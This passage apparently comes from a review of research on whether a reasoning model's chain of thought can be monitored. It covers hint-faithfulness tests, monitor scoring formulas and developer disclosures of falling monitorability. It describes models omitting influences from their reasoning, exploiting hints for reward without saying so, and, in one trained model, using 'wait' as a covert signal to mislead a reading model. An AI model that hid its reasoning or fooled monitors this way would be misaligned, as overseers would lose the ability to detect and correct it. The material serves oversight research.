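We can't tell much about what the argument means for oversight without knowing how much reasoning fits into a single pass. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models, with no chain of thought, on multiplying two four-digit numbers and on calculations with five to seven nested operations. Each model saw ten examples first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models, with and without counting from 1 to 100 as filler.

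| Model | Nested arithmetic | With filler | Multiplication | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 16.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes few sequential steps, even though few people can do it in their heads. A network can work out all 16 products of single digits at once and then add them in pairs. Nested operations are harder to do in parallel because they tend to depend on one another's results. All the models in the table except GPT-5.5 did much better at multiplication than at nested operations. We would expect this if the number of sequential steps were the main limit, but the models may also have had more practice at multiplication.

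GPT-5.5's score on nested arithmetic is the biggest problem for anyone who hopes to read a model's reasoning, but it should be treated with some caution. The researchers couldn't write the start of the model's reply for it, as they did for the others in the table, so the replies they scored may not be a fair sample. They also had no control over how the provider ran the model. If the score is right, the model can carry out a chain of five to seven operations without leaving any trace in the text. A problem long enough to make an older model write out its steps may be too short to make a newer one do so, so each new model needs its own test.

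Models also fail at problems that should need little computation. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on facts about a set of people until the models could answer 97% of questions about single facts. They still failed when a question combined two facts, such as the birth date of someone's closest friend. Extra training on combined questions helped the models answer new questions about the people in that training, but never about anyone else. *Omanic* (2026) reports that direct answers to multi-step questions were right only about 60% of the time even when the model could answer every component question separately.

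Some correct answers make a model seem to have reasoned through more steps than it did. The model may have learned a direct association between the first and last items in a chain and skipped the middle. Pan and colleagues describe a study in which accuracy fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers removed questions that allowed this shortcut.

None of these results shows a model doing more sequential work than its depth allows, but they do show that the depth limit poorly predicts what a given model will do without writing out intermediate steps. How much of its depth a model can use depends on its training, and a problem that is hard for people may need very little of that depth.

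### Why tokens might keep their ordinary meaning

A model that has to write something down could still write it in code, as in the Catalan list with 10 added to every number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect current models not to do this, because learning to predict human writing gives them a "natural language prior", a tendency to use words as people do. Levy and colleagues give much the same reason. Developers then reinforce this tendency by training the model to imitate good answers and to produce answers that people rate highly.

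The prior gets weaker when training also rewards something else. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model writes a chain of thought and receives a reward if its final answer is right, so training reinforces any use of tokens that helps it reach the right answer, whether or not people can follow it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this training still shapes the text less than the original training on human writing does, but that much more of it could change that. They present this as an expectation and don't measure it.

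A reward that works directly against readers is more dangerous. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B on school mathematics with a reward for correct answers minus the probability that an ordinary base model would reach the right answer from the same working. The trained model learned to state the right answer early, write a word such as "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong answer. The base model accepted the wrong answer, while the trained model returned to its first one. Every sentence was still in plain English, but "wait" had come to signal that the answer just stated was the one to keep.

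Developers can also design a model's reasoning trace to use special tokens that belong to no human language, as in *Thinking Without Words* (2026). The model may depend heavily on these tokens, and the limit on sequential work still applies, but a reader can't learn anything from them without a way to translate them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a test for private codes. Someone rewrites the chain of thought in different words with the same meaning and lets the model continue from the new version. If the model was relying on information that only it could read, the rewriting will probably destroy that information, and accuracy should drop. Unfamiliar wording can also lower accuracy when there is no private code, so in a 2025 study Fabien Roger lightly trained the model on the rewritten texts before making the comparison.

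### Right answers with invalid working

Ordinary chains of thought are hard to check line by line because a program can't reliably tell whether an English sentence follows from the ones before it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using iGSM, which generates artificial word problems and records which quantities each step should use.

In one of their problems, every manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in a salt marsh. The question is how many organs a salt marsh contains. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The correct solution has 21 manatees per salt marsh, 21 glands per manatee, 16 organs per manatee (21 + 18 = 39, less 23) and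 14 organs per salt marsh (the remainder of 21 × 16). The problem also mentions walruses, which are irrelevant to the answer.

Puduppully and colleagues trained a small 12-layer transformer from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations and tested it on problems of up to 23. The working in the training data was always correct and had no unnecessary steps. A program accepted the model's working only if every step used the right quantities, the arithmetic was correct, and the last step defined the quantity in the question.

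| Operations in the problem | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Correct answers with invalid working | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |

The second row is a share of the correct answers. At 23 operations, the model answered 2,376 of 4,096 problems correctly, but 750 of those answers came with invalid working. In 352 cases the checker couldn't parse the text, for example because the model used a symbol it had never defined. In another 384, the working would have looked fine to anyone who didn't compare it with the problem, but nearly all of these contained a step that used the wrong quantity.

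The model still reached the right answers despite these errors for fairly mundane reasons. In 234 cases, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one, or the step came out the same anyway. In another 119, the model later multiplied its mistake by zero. Zeros are so common in these problems that always answering 0 would score about 15%. Valid working was also still a strong clue that the answer was correct. The paper's counts imply that, at 23 operations, valid working led to the right answer 94% of the time and invalid working 32% of the time. These errors show that a correct answer doesn't prove the working was correct, but they give little reason to think that the model was reasoning by some other route or giving symbols a private meaning.

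The experiments on training text are a harder test of whether useful tokens have to be readable. Puduppully and colleagues trained further models on chains of thought in which they had shuffled the tokens of the opening sentences. They trained others on chains of thought taken from a different problem, or on answers alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Working in the training data | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
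|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All sentences scrambled | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| From a different problem | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The models learned to write scrambled openings of their own, and none of their working passed the check. Yet light scrambling barely reduced accuracy. Because the scrambling always ran to the end of a sentence, the 10% version affected 21% of the tokens. With 30% scrambled, the model still did far better than one that wrote no working. In one example from that model, the first readable line copies the correct value, 13, from a symbol called B, which the text never legibly defines. The model had added 22 and 14, modulo 23, either in the jumble of words, numbers and equals signs before that line or in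 its internal computation.

Light scrambling probably did so little damage because the opening steps didn't need the text. The model that wrote no working still solved at least 98% of problems with up to five operations, so it could do a few steps internally. Its accuracy then fell to 58% at ten operations and 25% at fifteen, not far above the score for always answering 0. The models that wrote working for the wrong problem declined in much the same way. This pattern is expected under the necessity argument, in which short problems fit into a forward pass and longer ones need text with useful content. Puduppully and colleagues agree that their results are consistent with the argument, but add that working can be necessary without being correct.

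The researchers claim only that a correct answer and valid working are separate things, and that the link between them weakens on problems harder than those in training. They didn't measure faithfulness, and they don't claim that chains of thought are unimportant or that invalid working means no useful reasoning took place inside the model. They also warn against applying their figures directly to the leading models, which are far larger.

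Another reason for that caution is that these small models never had the natural language prior that Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on. They learned only from generated problems, and some learned from deliberately scrambled text. Their behaviour therefore isn't evidence that a model trained on human writing uses words in private ways. It does show that needing the text doesn't by itself make a model write readably. Readability has to come from training, and further training of a different kind could remove it.

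## What a chain of thought omits and what a monitor can still learn from it

A chain of thought in plain English can leave out whatever decided the answer. Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-14B, an open reasoning model, a multiple-choice question about Pope Urban II's remarks on Jerusalem, and the model correctly chose the option about pilgrimages. When they added that a Stanford professor favoured an option about trade routes, the model chose trade routes. The researchers could tell that the professor's opinion had mattered by comparing the two runs, but someone who had only the second would need the chain of thought to show it.

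### The hint experiment

Researchers have turned this comparison into a standard test:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint, or cue, that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues such as a supposed expert's opinion shifted models' answers without appearing in their chains of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

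*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open reasoning models. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each question, Young picked one wrong option at random and pointed all six hints at it, so differences between hints couldn't come from some wrong answers being more tempting than others. Five hints added text to the prompt. The sixth only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and Young left it out of the comparison because it changed only 186 answers.

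The five text hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the runs that included one. Young used two methods to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 read each chain of thought and decided whether it relied on the hint to reach the answer. A passing mention didn't count. The second method accepted any chain of thought that contained certain phrases, such as "professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three other models. The table gives the percentage of changed answers that each method counted as acknowledged.

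| What the hint claims about the wrong option | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags in the prompt label it as the answer key | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone found it by breaking into the answer key | 79.4 | 88.4 |
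| All five | 69.7 | 82.6 |

The professor hint ranks second from last by one method and first by the other. Nearly every affected chain of thought mentioned the professor, but in almost half of them Claude Sonnet 4 didn't find that the argument relied on the professor's opinion. For example, a model might write that the professor favours trade routes and then build a historical case for them. Whether that counts as acknowledgement depends on whether the reader is looking for a mention of the professor or for an argument that relies on the professor's opinion.

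Acknowledgement rates also varied between models, from 39.7% to 89.9% as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, and had almost no relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found for it. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the judge accepted more as an acknowledgement. It is therefore hard to treat an acknowledgement rate as a fixed property of a model.

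Young also searched for hint-related keywords in the reasoning and the final reply separately. On average, they appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement in what they tell users, but the evidence doesn't establish this. A short reply leaves out most of the reasoning whether or not a hint was involved, and Young didn't measure how often other considerations were left out too. Either way, a monitor that sees only the reply will miss most of these influences, even when the model wrote them down. Li and colleagues warn that the summaries some developers release in place of the full reasoning can also lose material that a monitor needs, such as hesitations and changes of direction.

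### What an omission proves

If a hint reliably changes the answer but doesn't appear in the text, the text has left out a cause. Comparing one run with the hint to one without it gives weaker evidence. When the model is torn between two options, almost any extra sentence might tip it, and with only three wrong options, some switches will land on the hinted one by coincidence. Young ran each version once, with the temperature at zero to remove random sampling. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, so the totals are more informative than any one case.

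An omission is also weak evidence about the rest of the text. A chain of thought might fail to mention the professor and still accurately describe how the model eliminated two of the other options. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to calling such a text unfaithful, arguing that this assumes a model's internal computation can be read out cleanly as a step-by-step narrative. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, any explanation simplifies. That is a reasonable defence of the model, but the omission still matters, whatever its cause, to someone who needs to know whether a doctor's offhand suggestion swayed a diagnosis.

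A model's silence about a cue is even harder to interpret when its answer stays the same. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and that many models didn't mention the cue in these cases either. It treats this silence as hidden unfaithfulness, but if the cue had no effect, the model had no influence to report. The cue may instead have made the wrong answer more likely, but still not the most likely, and a test that records only the final choice can't distinguish between these possibilities.

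Mentioning an influence also doesn't prove that a chain of thought is faithful. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 73% of the chains of thought they examined referred to the expert's opinion, but the researchers couldn't establish that the model had accurately described how that opinion affected its answer.

Some omissions might matter less than the totals suggest. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern held generally, models would tend to write down the influences people most want to catch. But when Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning that taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

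### Clues that take work to use

Most of these hints give the model an answer. Using one takes almost no reasoning, so the model can do it without writing anything about it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, argued in August 2025 that this makes hint experiments a poor guide to what a monitor would catch in more serious cases.

METR gave models questions that they couldn't feasibly answer without a clue, and had an automated monitor read the chain of thought to tell whether the model had used one. Some clues took more work to use than others. To invent an example, one clue might state that the answer is 53, while another might give a program that the model has to trace line by line to get the answer. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), when a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, the monitor could almost always tell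 from the text that the model had used it.

The design avoids one weakness of the usual hint experiment, in which a model's switch between four options may be a coincidence. If the model can't answer a question without the clue, a right answer is strong evidence that it used the clue.

METR's finding is compatible with the hint experiments. A professor's opinion can sway an answer within one forward pass, but the model has to write out the intermediate results of a long calculation. The implications for oversight depend on the behaviour, because a biased judgement may need no written reasoning, while planning and carrying out a complicated attack probably needs a lot. METR concludes only that monitoring "may be promising" for detecting reasoning about complex harmful actions.

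In practice, METR used simple monitoring of this kind to find and catalogue cases in which models cheated on its evaluations, and an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning before release detected many more. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* notes OpenAI's claim that its monitoring system would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The system wasn't running at the time, so that claim is untested.

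The main weakness of METR's argument is that fewer clues need written reasoning as models improve, as GPT-5.5's results on nested arithmetic suggest.

### Scoring a monitor

Hint experiments check whether the text contains one kind of statement. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan and colleagues measured instead how well a second model could infer things from the text, whatever form the evidence took. Their public tests fall into three groups, which *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) summarises:

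- **Intervention tests** change the model's input, for example by adding a cue, and ask the monitor whether that change influenced the response.
- **Process tests** ask whether the reasoning reveals the steps needed to solve the task, such as the chain of lemmas in a proof.
- **Outcome-property tests** ask the monitor to predict some property of the final response from the reasoning.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* uses a version in which the monitor gets the chain of thought and some context about the task, but not the final answer. A monitor that also got the answer might not need the reasoning.

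Scoring the intervention tests is tricky because nobody can tell, for an individual response, whether the cue caused the answer. The model might have given that answer anyway. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, set out how the score deals with this. Researchers sample many responses with and without the cue. If a₁ is the share that give the cued answer when the cue is present and a₀ the share when it is absent, then the cue must account for at least this fraction of the cued answers:

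R = (a₁ − a₀) / a₁

A good monitor should flag at least that fraction. If it flags a share f of them, its true positive rate is f/R, up to a maximum of 1. The full score, called g-mean², also takes account of false alarms:

g-mean² = min(1, f/R) × √(N₀ × N₁)

N₀ is the share of responses without the cue that the monitor correctly does not flag. N₁ is the same share for responses where the cue was present but the model gave some other answer.

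Suppose a model gives the cued answer in 20 of 100 responses without the cue and 60 of 100 with it. R is then 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so the cue accounts for at least 40 of the 60. The monitor flags 36 of the 60, so f is 0.6 and the true positive rate is 0.9. It wrongly flags 5 of the 100 responses without the cue, so N₀ is 0.95. It also wrongly flags 4 of the 40 responses in which the model saw the cue but answered differently, so N₁ is 0.9. The score is 0.9 × √(0.95 × 0.9), or about 0.83.

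A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. Under plain accuracy, it can score above zero, as the constant guess in Li and colleagues' security experiment showed.

A monitor that flagged the wrong 40 of the 60 cued answers would still get the maximum detection score, because the formula counts flags regardless of which responses they belong to. This limitation follows from the problem the score is meant to solve.

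Researchers also have to choose which questions to score, since a question on which the cue had no effect can't test whether the monitor notices an effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies these tests to a new model called Beam, uses 30 responses for each version of a prompt, so some cues will appear to have an effect by chance. Beam's developers therefore use some responses to choose the questions and the others to calculate the score. Using the same responses for both would favour questions on which chance had exaggerated the effect.

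The tests don't depend on how a model generates its text, and Engels and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma and Gemma got similar scores.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps people predict what the model will do next. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of a patient's age, someone who believes the explanation should expect a different diagnosis for a much younger patient.

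Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a score. A second model, the predictor, sees a question and the first model's answer, and guesses how the first model will answer a slightly different question. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. Normalized simulatability gain, or NSG, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

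NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it. In one of Lewis-Lim and colleagues' tests, predictors correctly guessed 64.2% of the answers of Olmo3-7B, a small open model, without seeing its chain of thought and 77.9% when they could see it. They gained 13.7 of a possible 35.8 percentage points, so NSG was about 38%. A negative NSG would mean that reading the explanation made predictions worse.

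Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has diabetes or whether an employee is likely to leave. The questions in each pair came from real data sets and differed in at most two features. The explanations helped for every model, with NSG between 11% and 36.5%. Most experiments used explanations that the models wrote for users, but the researchers reached the same conclusion with chains of thought.

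They see their method as a replacement for hint experiments, which become uninformative once models stop following hints. The leading models may well be doing so, but the 12 models Young tested still followed between 20% and 45% of hints on average, so hint experiments still work on many open models.

Some explanations were much worse than the average. Between 5% and 15% led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It chose to drive on and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, killing the men.

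It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from information the model has about itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from a range of about 30–36% to 28–33%. The drop was consistent across all five model families, so the original explanations seem to contain some information that another model lacks. Still, explanations from a model with no access to the original model's workings provided around nine tenths of the benefit.

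Even a perfect NSG wouldn't reveal the procedure a model used. The two rules for the Catalan numbers always produce the same list, so someone who wrongly believed that a program used the ratio rule would predict every number correctly. NSG is still useful because it shows whether an explanation captures how a model's answers vary with its inputs, but many kinds of internal computation could produce the same answers.

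### How the two measures can disagree

Lewis-Lim and colleagues applied both scores to the same models. They trained three small reasoning models to write shorter chains of thought, using three methods and several target lengths, which produced 15 trained versions. NSG fell significantly in 11 of them. But a monitor could still detect when a user's known opinions had influenced the answer. On that test, g-mean² fell by no more than 0.08 in any version, although some chains of thought were 70% shorter. Even a short chain of thought can mention that the user leans left, but it may leave out some of the dozen features that a medical judgement can depend on.

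In most of the affected models, the main reason for the difference is instead inconsistency, which caused over half of the overall loss and which no explanation could have made up for. Before the extra training, for example, Olmo3-7B diagnosed diabetes almost entirely from glucose levels and named glucose as the deciding factor in its chains of thought. After one kind of training, it still presented glucose as the main risk, but its answers had become erratic, and it said "yes" for around half of the patients with borderline levels. Its NSG on these questions fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

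Lewis-Lim and colleagues call this a loss of faithfulness, which seems slightly misleading. If the model decides differently each time, a chain of thought could describe one run accurately and still be useless for predicting the next. It would be fairer to say that the explanation no longer generalises.

In some cases, reading the reasoning also misled the predictors. Two patients differed only in their genetic risk, which was low for the first and medium for the second. The original Olmo3-7B answered "no" for the first and "yes" for the second. Its reasoning about the first patient considered genetic risk, set it aside, and settled on glucose. After reading this reasoning, all three predictors expected another "no" for the second patient, but they all correctly guessed "yes" when they hadn't read it.

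Monitoring worked less well when the influence was a misleading remark in a medical question, such as a claim that most of the user's colleagues favoured one diagnosis. With the shortest reasoning, the monitoring score for one model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The model often still mentioned the remark, but presented it as confirming a conclusion reached on clinical grounds. Such responses rose from 11% to 37%. A keyword search would count them as acknowledgements, but a monitor reading the argument has no reason to suspect that the remark decided the answer.

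### When detection and explanation come apart

In Li and colleagues' security study, the monitor failed despite some internal evidence about the reasoning. The monitor succeeded in their study of expert opinions, where the researchers looked for a mechanism but did not find one.

In the security study, models analysed 200 pieces of code for vulnerabilities. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect whether the reasoning included steps such as tracing how data flows through the program. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores alone prove little, because the model was rereading its own reasoning at the time and classifiers given only the text did about as well. Removing a direction from the activations provided better evidence, because it changed some verdicts and eliminated the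 step of identifying a vulnerability from 13 of the 27 analyses that had contained it.

The jury of language models that graded these analyses did worse than a constant guess for all three models tested. It marked only 4 of 34 wrong analyses as incorrect. When Li and colleagues required it to quote code in support of each point, it rejected almost every analysis. The null-character case shows the kind of error the jury missed. The analysis claimed that one function would measure a string as shorter than the others treated it, so the copy would overflow its buffer. But all the functions involved stop at the same null character, so the mismatch can't arise.

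A human expert who received the same material as the jury agreed moderately with the original human grades (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The jury scored only about 0.15. The material was therefore good enough for a person to do better. The jury needed to understand C, and a more faithful chain of thought wouldn't have given it that understanding.

In the other study, the model chose the expert's wrong option on 112 of 398 questions, including 48 that it had answered correctly without the endorsement.

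To look for the mechanism, the researchers copied in activations from the run without the endorsement, a method called activation patching, and measured how far each replacement restored the model's original preference:

restoration = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

Here m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the hinted one. If m is 4 without the endorsement, −2 with it, and 1 after patching, the patch has restored half of the difference. A patch that isolates the expert's influence should restore more in cases where the answer changed than in cases where it didn't. In an initial scan, the researchers found places in the network where patching seemed to have this effect, but the effect disappeared when they retested those places and tried new cases. The influence may be spread across the network, or their methods may have been too crude to find it.

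The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the effect of removing the direction in the security study was of only borderline statistical significance, and the monitor in the other study didn't need the chain of thought. Li and colleagues say they haven't proved that the properties are fully independent. But a few examples are enough to support their main point that evidence for one property can't substitute for evidence of the other.

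They give the example of a university that audits a tutoring assistant. Based on the second study, the university could use the monitor to flag answers swayed by an expert's opinion, at least on similar questions. But it couldn't present the chain of thought to students as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

The same reasoning explains why some developers now report how much a monitor gains from reading the chain of thought, compared with seeing only what the model did. If a monitor does equally well without the text, its success is no evidence that the text is informative. (How much individual steps of the text affect the answer is a separate matter, which takes other experiments to measure.)

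### What developers have reported since September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". It also reported that the model could do many more tasks without any chain of thought. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a review of what developers had published up to mid-October, finds related concerns at the other two leading companies. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, but still judged its reasoning legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, although its internal audits suggest that unfaithful reasoning is becoming less common as models improve.

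The two parts of OpenAI's disclosure are related. METR's argument applies to tasks that a model can't do without writing, so a monitor can learn less from a model that needs to write less. Press reports also suggest that GPT-6 Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. That would raise its opaque serial depth, but OpenAI hasn't definitively confirmed the reports.

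OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra was substantially better than its predecessors at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Anthropic reported a slight increase in this ability for Claude Mythos 5.1, and Google DeepMind found no increase for Gemini 4 Argon after allowing for the length of the reasoning. A model would probably need this ability in order to hide its reasoning from a monitor on purpose, but having it doesn't mean the model will use it that way. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on what the researchers asked the models to control and which monitoring test they used.

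Readers can't tell from these disclosures which company's models are easiest to monitor, or how much monitorability has fallen across the industry, because each developer relies mainly on private tests and chooses its own measures. Outsiders can more easily check reports such as the one on Beam, which uses Guan and colleagues' public tests and compares the model with an open one that exposes its full reasoning. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite the decline it had measured, so publishing results evidently isn't enough to stop a developer from accepting a less monitorable model.

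## When the answer was settled and which steps mattered

A finished chain of thought is one of many that the model could have written. Someone who can run the model can stop it partway through and make it answer immediately, or have it continue many times from the same point. These experiments can show when the model's answer stopped changing and which steps made that answer more likely, both of which are hard to tell from the text alone.

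### Interrupting the model

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted reasoning models before any reasoning and again after each sentence of it. Each time, they inserted the marker that ends the model's reasoning, then the opening words of an answer, and recorded how the model completed the answer. A chain of thought with six sentences therefore gives seven of these forced answers.

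Suppose the forced answers to a multiple-choice question are C, C, B, C, D, D and D. The last change comes with the fourth sentence, so the model wrote the fifth and sixth after its answer had settled. The B lasted only one sentence. Such brief flips happened about three times per chain of thought on multiple-choice and mathematics questions, so the researchers also calculated smoothed results, which count a change only if the new answer lasts several sentences.

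Qwen3-4B, a small open model, changed its answer on only 32% of questions, averaged over four tasks. When it did, it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The table gives the smoothed results for each task.

| Task | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last change | Share of all reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 67.0% | 867 | 43% |
| Mathematics with numeric answers | 23.5% | 1,193 | 52% |
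| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 107 | 45% |
| Choosing a software tool | 98.8% | 856 | 57% |

The 32% figure combines tasks with very different results. Reasoning almost never changed the model's choice of tool, but it changed more than three quarters of the numeric answers. This fits the argument that models need to write more when a problem takes more sequential steps. The 760-token figure is rough. Without smoothing, the average over the four tasks is about 550, and the figure for choosing a tool seems to rest on about a dozen cases, since the answer changed in only 1.2% of 1,000. On three harder sets of questions, including the 2026 AIME, models still wrote 32% to 67% of their reasoning after their answer last changed.

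A forced answer is the one the model would give if it had to stop reasoning at that point, and it may be a guess. On multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues recorded only the option with the highest probability. If that option started at 30% and ended at 95%, the answer would count as unchanged, even though the reasoning had made the model much more confident.

### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

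In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for the answer inside the model before it had written any reasoning. They used five small models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about someone using an iPhone at Iwo Jima contains an anachronism.

The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. They averaged these over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

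w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

For a new question, activations that point in the direction of w predict a "yes". On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these predictions scored above 0.98 for every model on anachronisms and social norms. They scored between 0.81 and 0.96 on the plausibility of statements about sports, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction.

Logical deduction was also the task where a chain of thought helped most. The largest model, Gemma 2 9B, got 65% of these questions right without a chain of thought and 90% with one, but its accuracy on anachronisms barely changed. So the answer seems to be present in advance mainly when the model has little need to reason in text.

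To test whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations at every token the model wrote. This flipped answers more often than adding a random vector of the same length at right angles to w. One model had correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi. After the researchers pushed it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. Another model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

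A model that has settled on an answer may therefore invent reasons for it, but the experiment doesn't show how often this happens without steering. In a sample of 200 flipped responses, a language model acting as judge found that 108 both contained false statements and reached a conclusion that didn't follow from them, so many of the flips may reflect damaged reasoning. The steering also acted on the tokens in which the model stated its answer, and may have changed some answers directly.

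The results were much weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason at length. The probe did well only on anachronisms, and steering rarely changed an answer. Yet Datta and colleagues found that the same model, at its highest reasoning setting, kept one answer throughout on 64% of multiple-choice questions. The two studies used different questions, which may explain the difference. Forcing an answer also gives the model more forward passes to work one out, so it could give an answer that a simple probe can't find beforehand.

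### What the later text may be for

Text that comes after the answer has settled can still be useful as a check. Suppose checking corrects a wrong answer on one problem in twenty. On the other nineteen, the forced answers would stay the same, and the check would look unnecessary. But nobody knows in advance which problem the check will correct, and the last change of answer can be identified only once the model has finished.

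Datta and colleagues tested this indirectly by training a probe to predict, from the model's activations, whether its current answer would be its final one. They then used the probe to stop the reasoning early. Most of the text this removed was unnecessary, though not all of it. Cutting 500 tokens per question lowered accuracy by less than 2%, and cutting 1,000 tokens on the mathematics problems lowered it by about 4%.

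A model can also revise an answer it settled on early. Cox and colleagues found that replacing the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis changed no more than 20% of answers in most of their tests. They then replaced it with reasoning that contained a subtle mistake pointing to the opposite answer. On anachronisms, where the models hardly needed to write anything, this changed between 52% and 78% of answers. They say the model holds its early answer "defeasibly", meaning that it will give the answer up when the text contradicts it.

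*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of thought with a long check near the end, in which a model works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's first approach led to 5 × 4 = 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the correct answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model started converting the number to decimal. It got 419,430, calculated that this takes 19 binary digits, and noticed the conflict with 20. It then rechecked both conversions and worked out that leading zeros don't count. The answer stayed at 19, but a mistake in either conversion could have led the model back to 20.

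Checking does not always fix a mistake. In another example from the same paper, the model had to compare how many 4s and 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It counted 48 numbers ending in 4, when there are 49. Later it wrote that the difference seemed large, and this sentence made it 32 percentage points more likely to say it would go through each step again. The doubt did lead to more checking, but the final answer was still wrong.

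### Letting the model continue

Forcing the model to answer early doesn't reveal the turning point in the binary problem. In sentence 13 the model has only announced a plan, so if it's forced to answer there, it can't yet give the answer the plan will lead to. Bogdan and colleagues instead used resampling, letting the model continue to the end 100 times from each sentence. The share of correct answers fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12 and jumped at sentence 13.

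An answer can be settled in two ways. The model may already be able to state the answer, or it may be very likely to reach the answer but unable to state it yet. Interrupting the model tests for the first, and resampling tests for the second.

Du and colleagues use resampling to define the importance of a step. They borrow the term advantage from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

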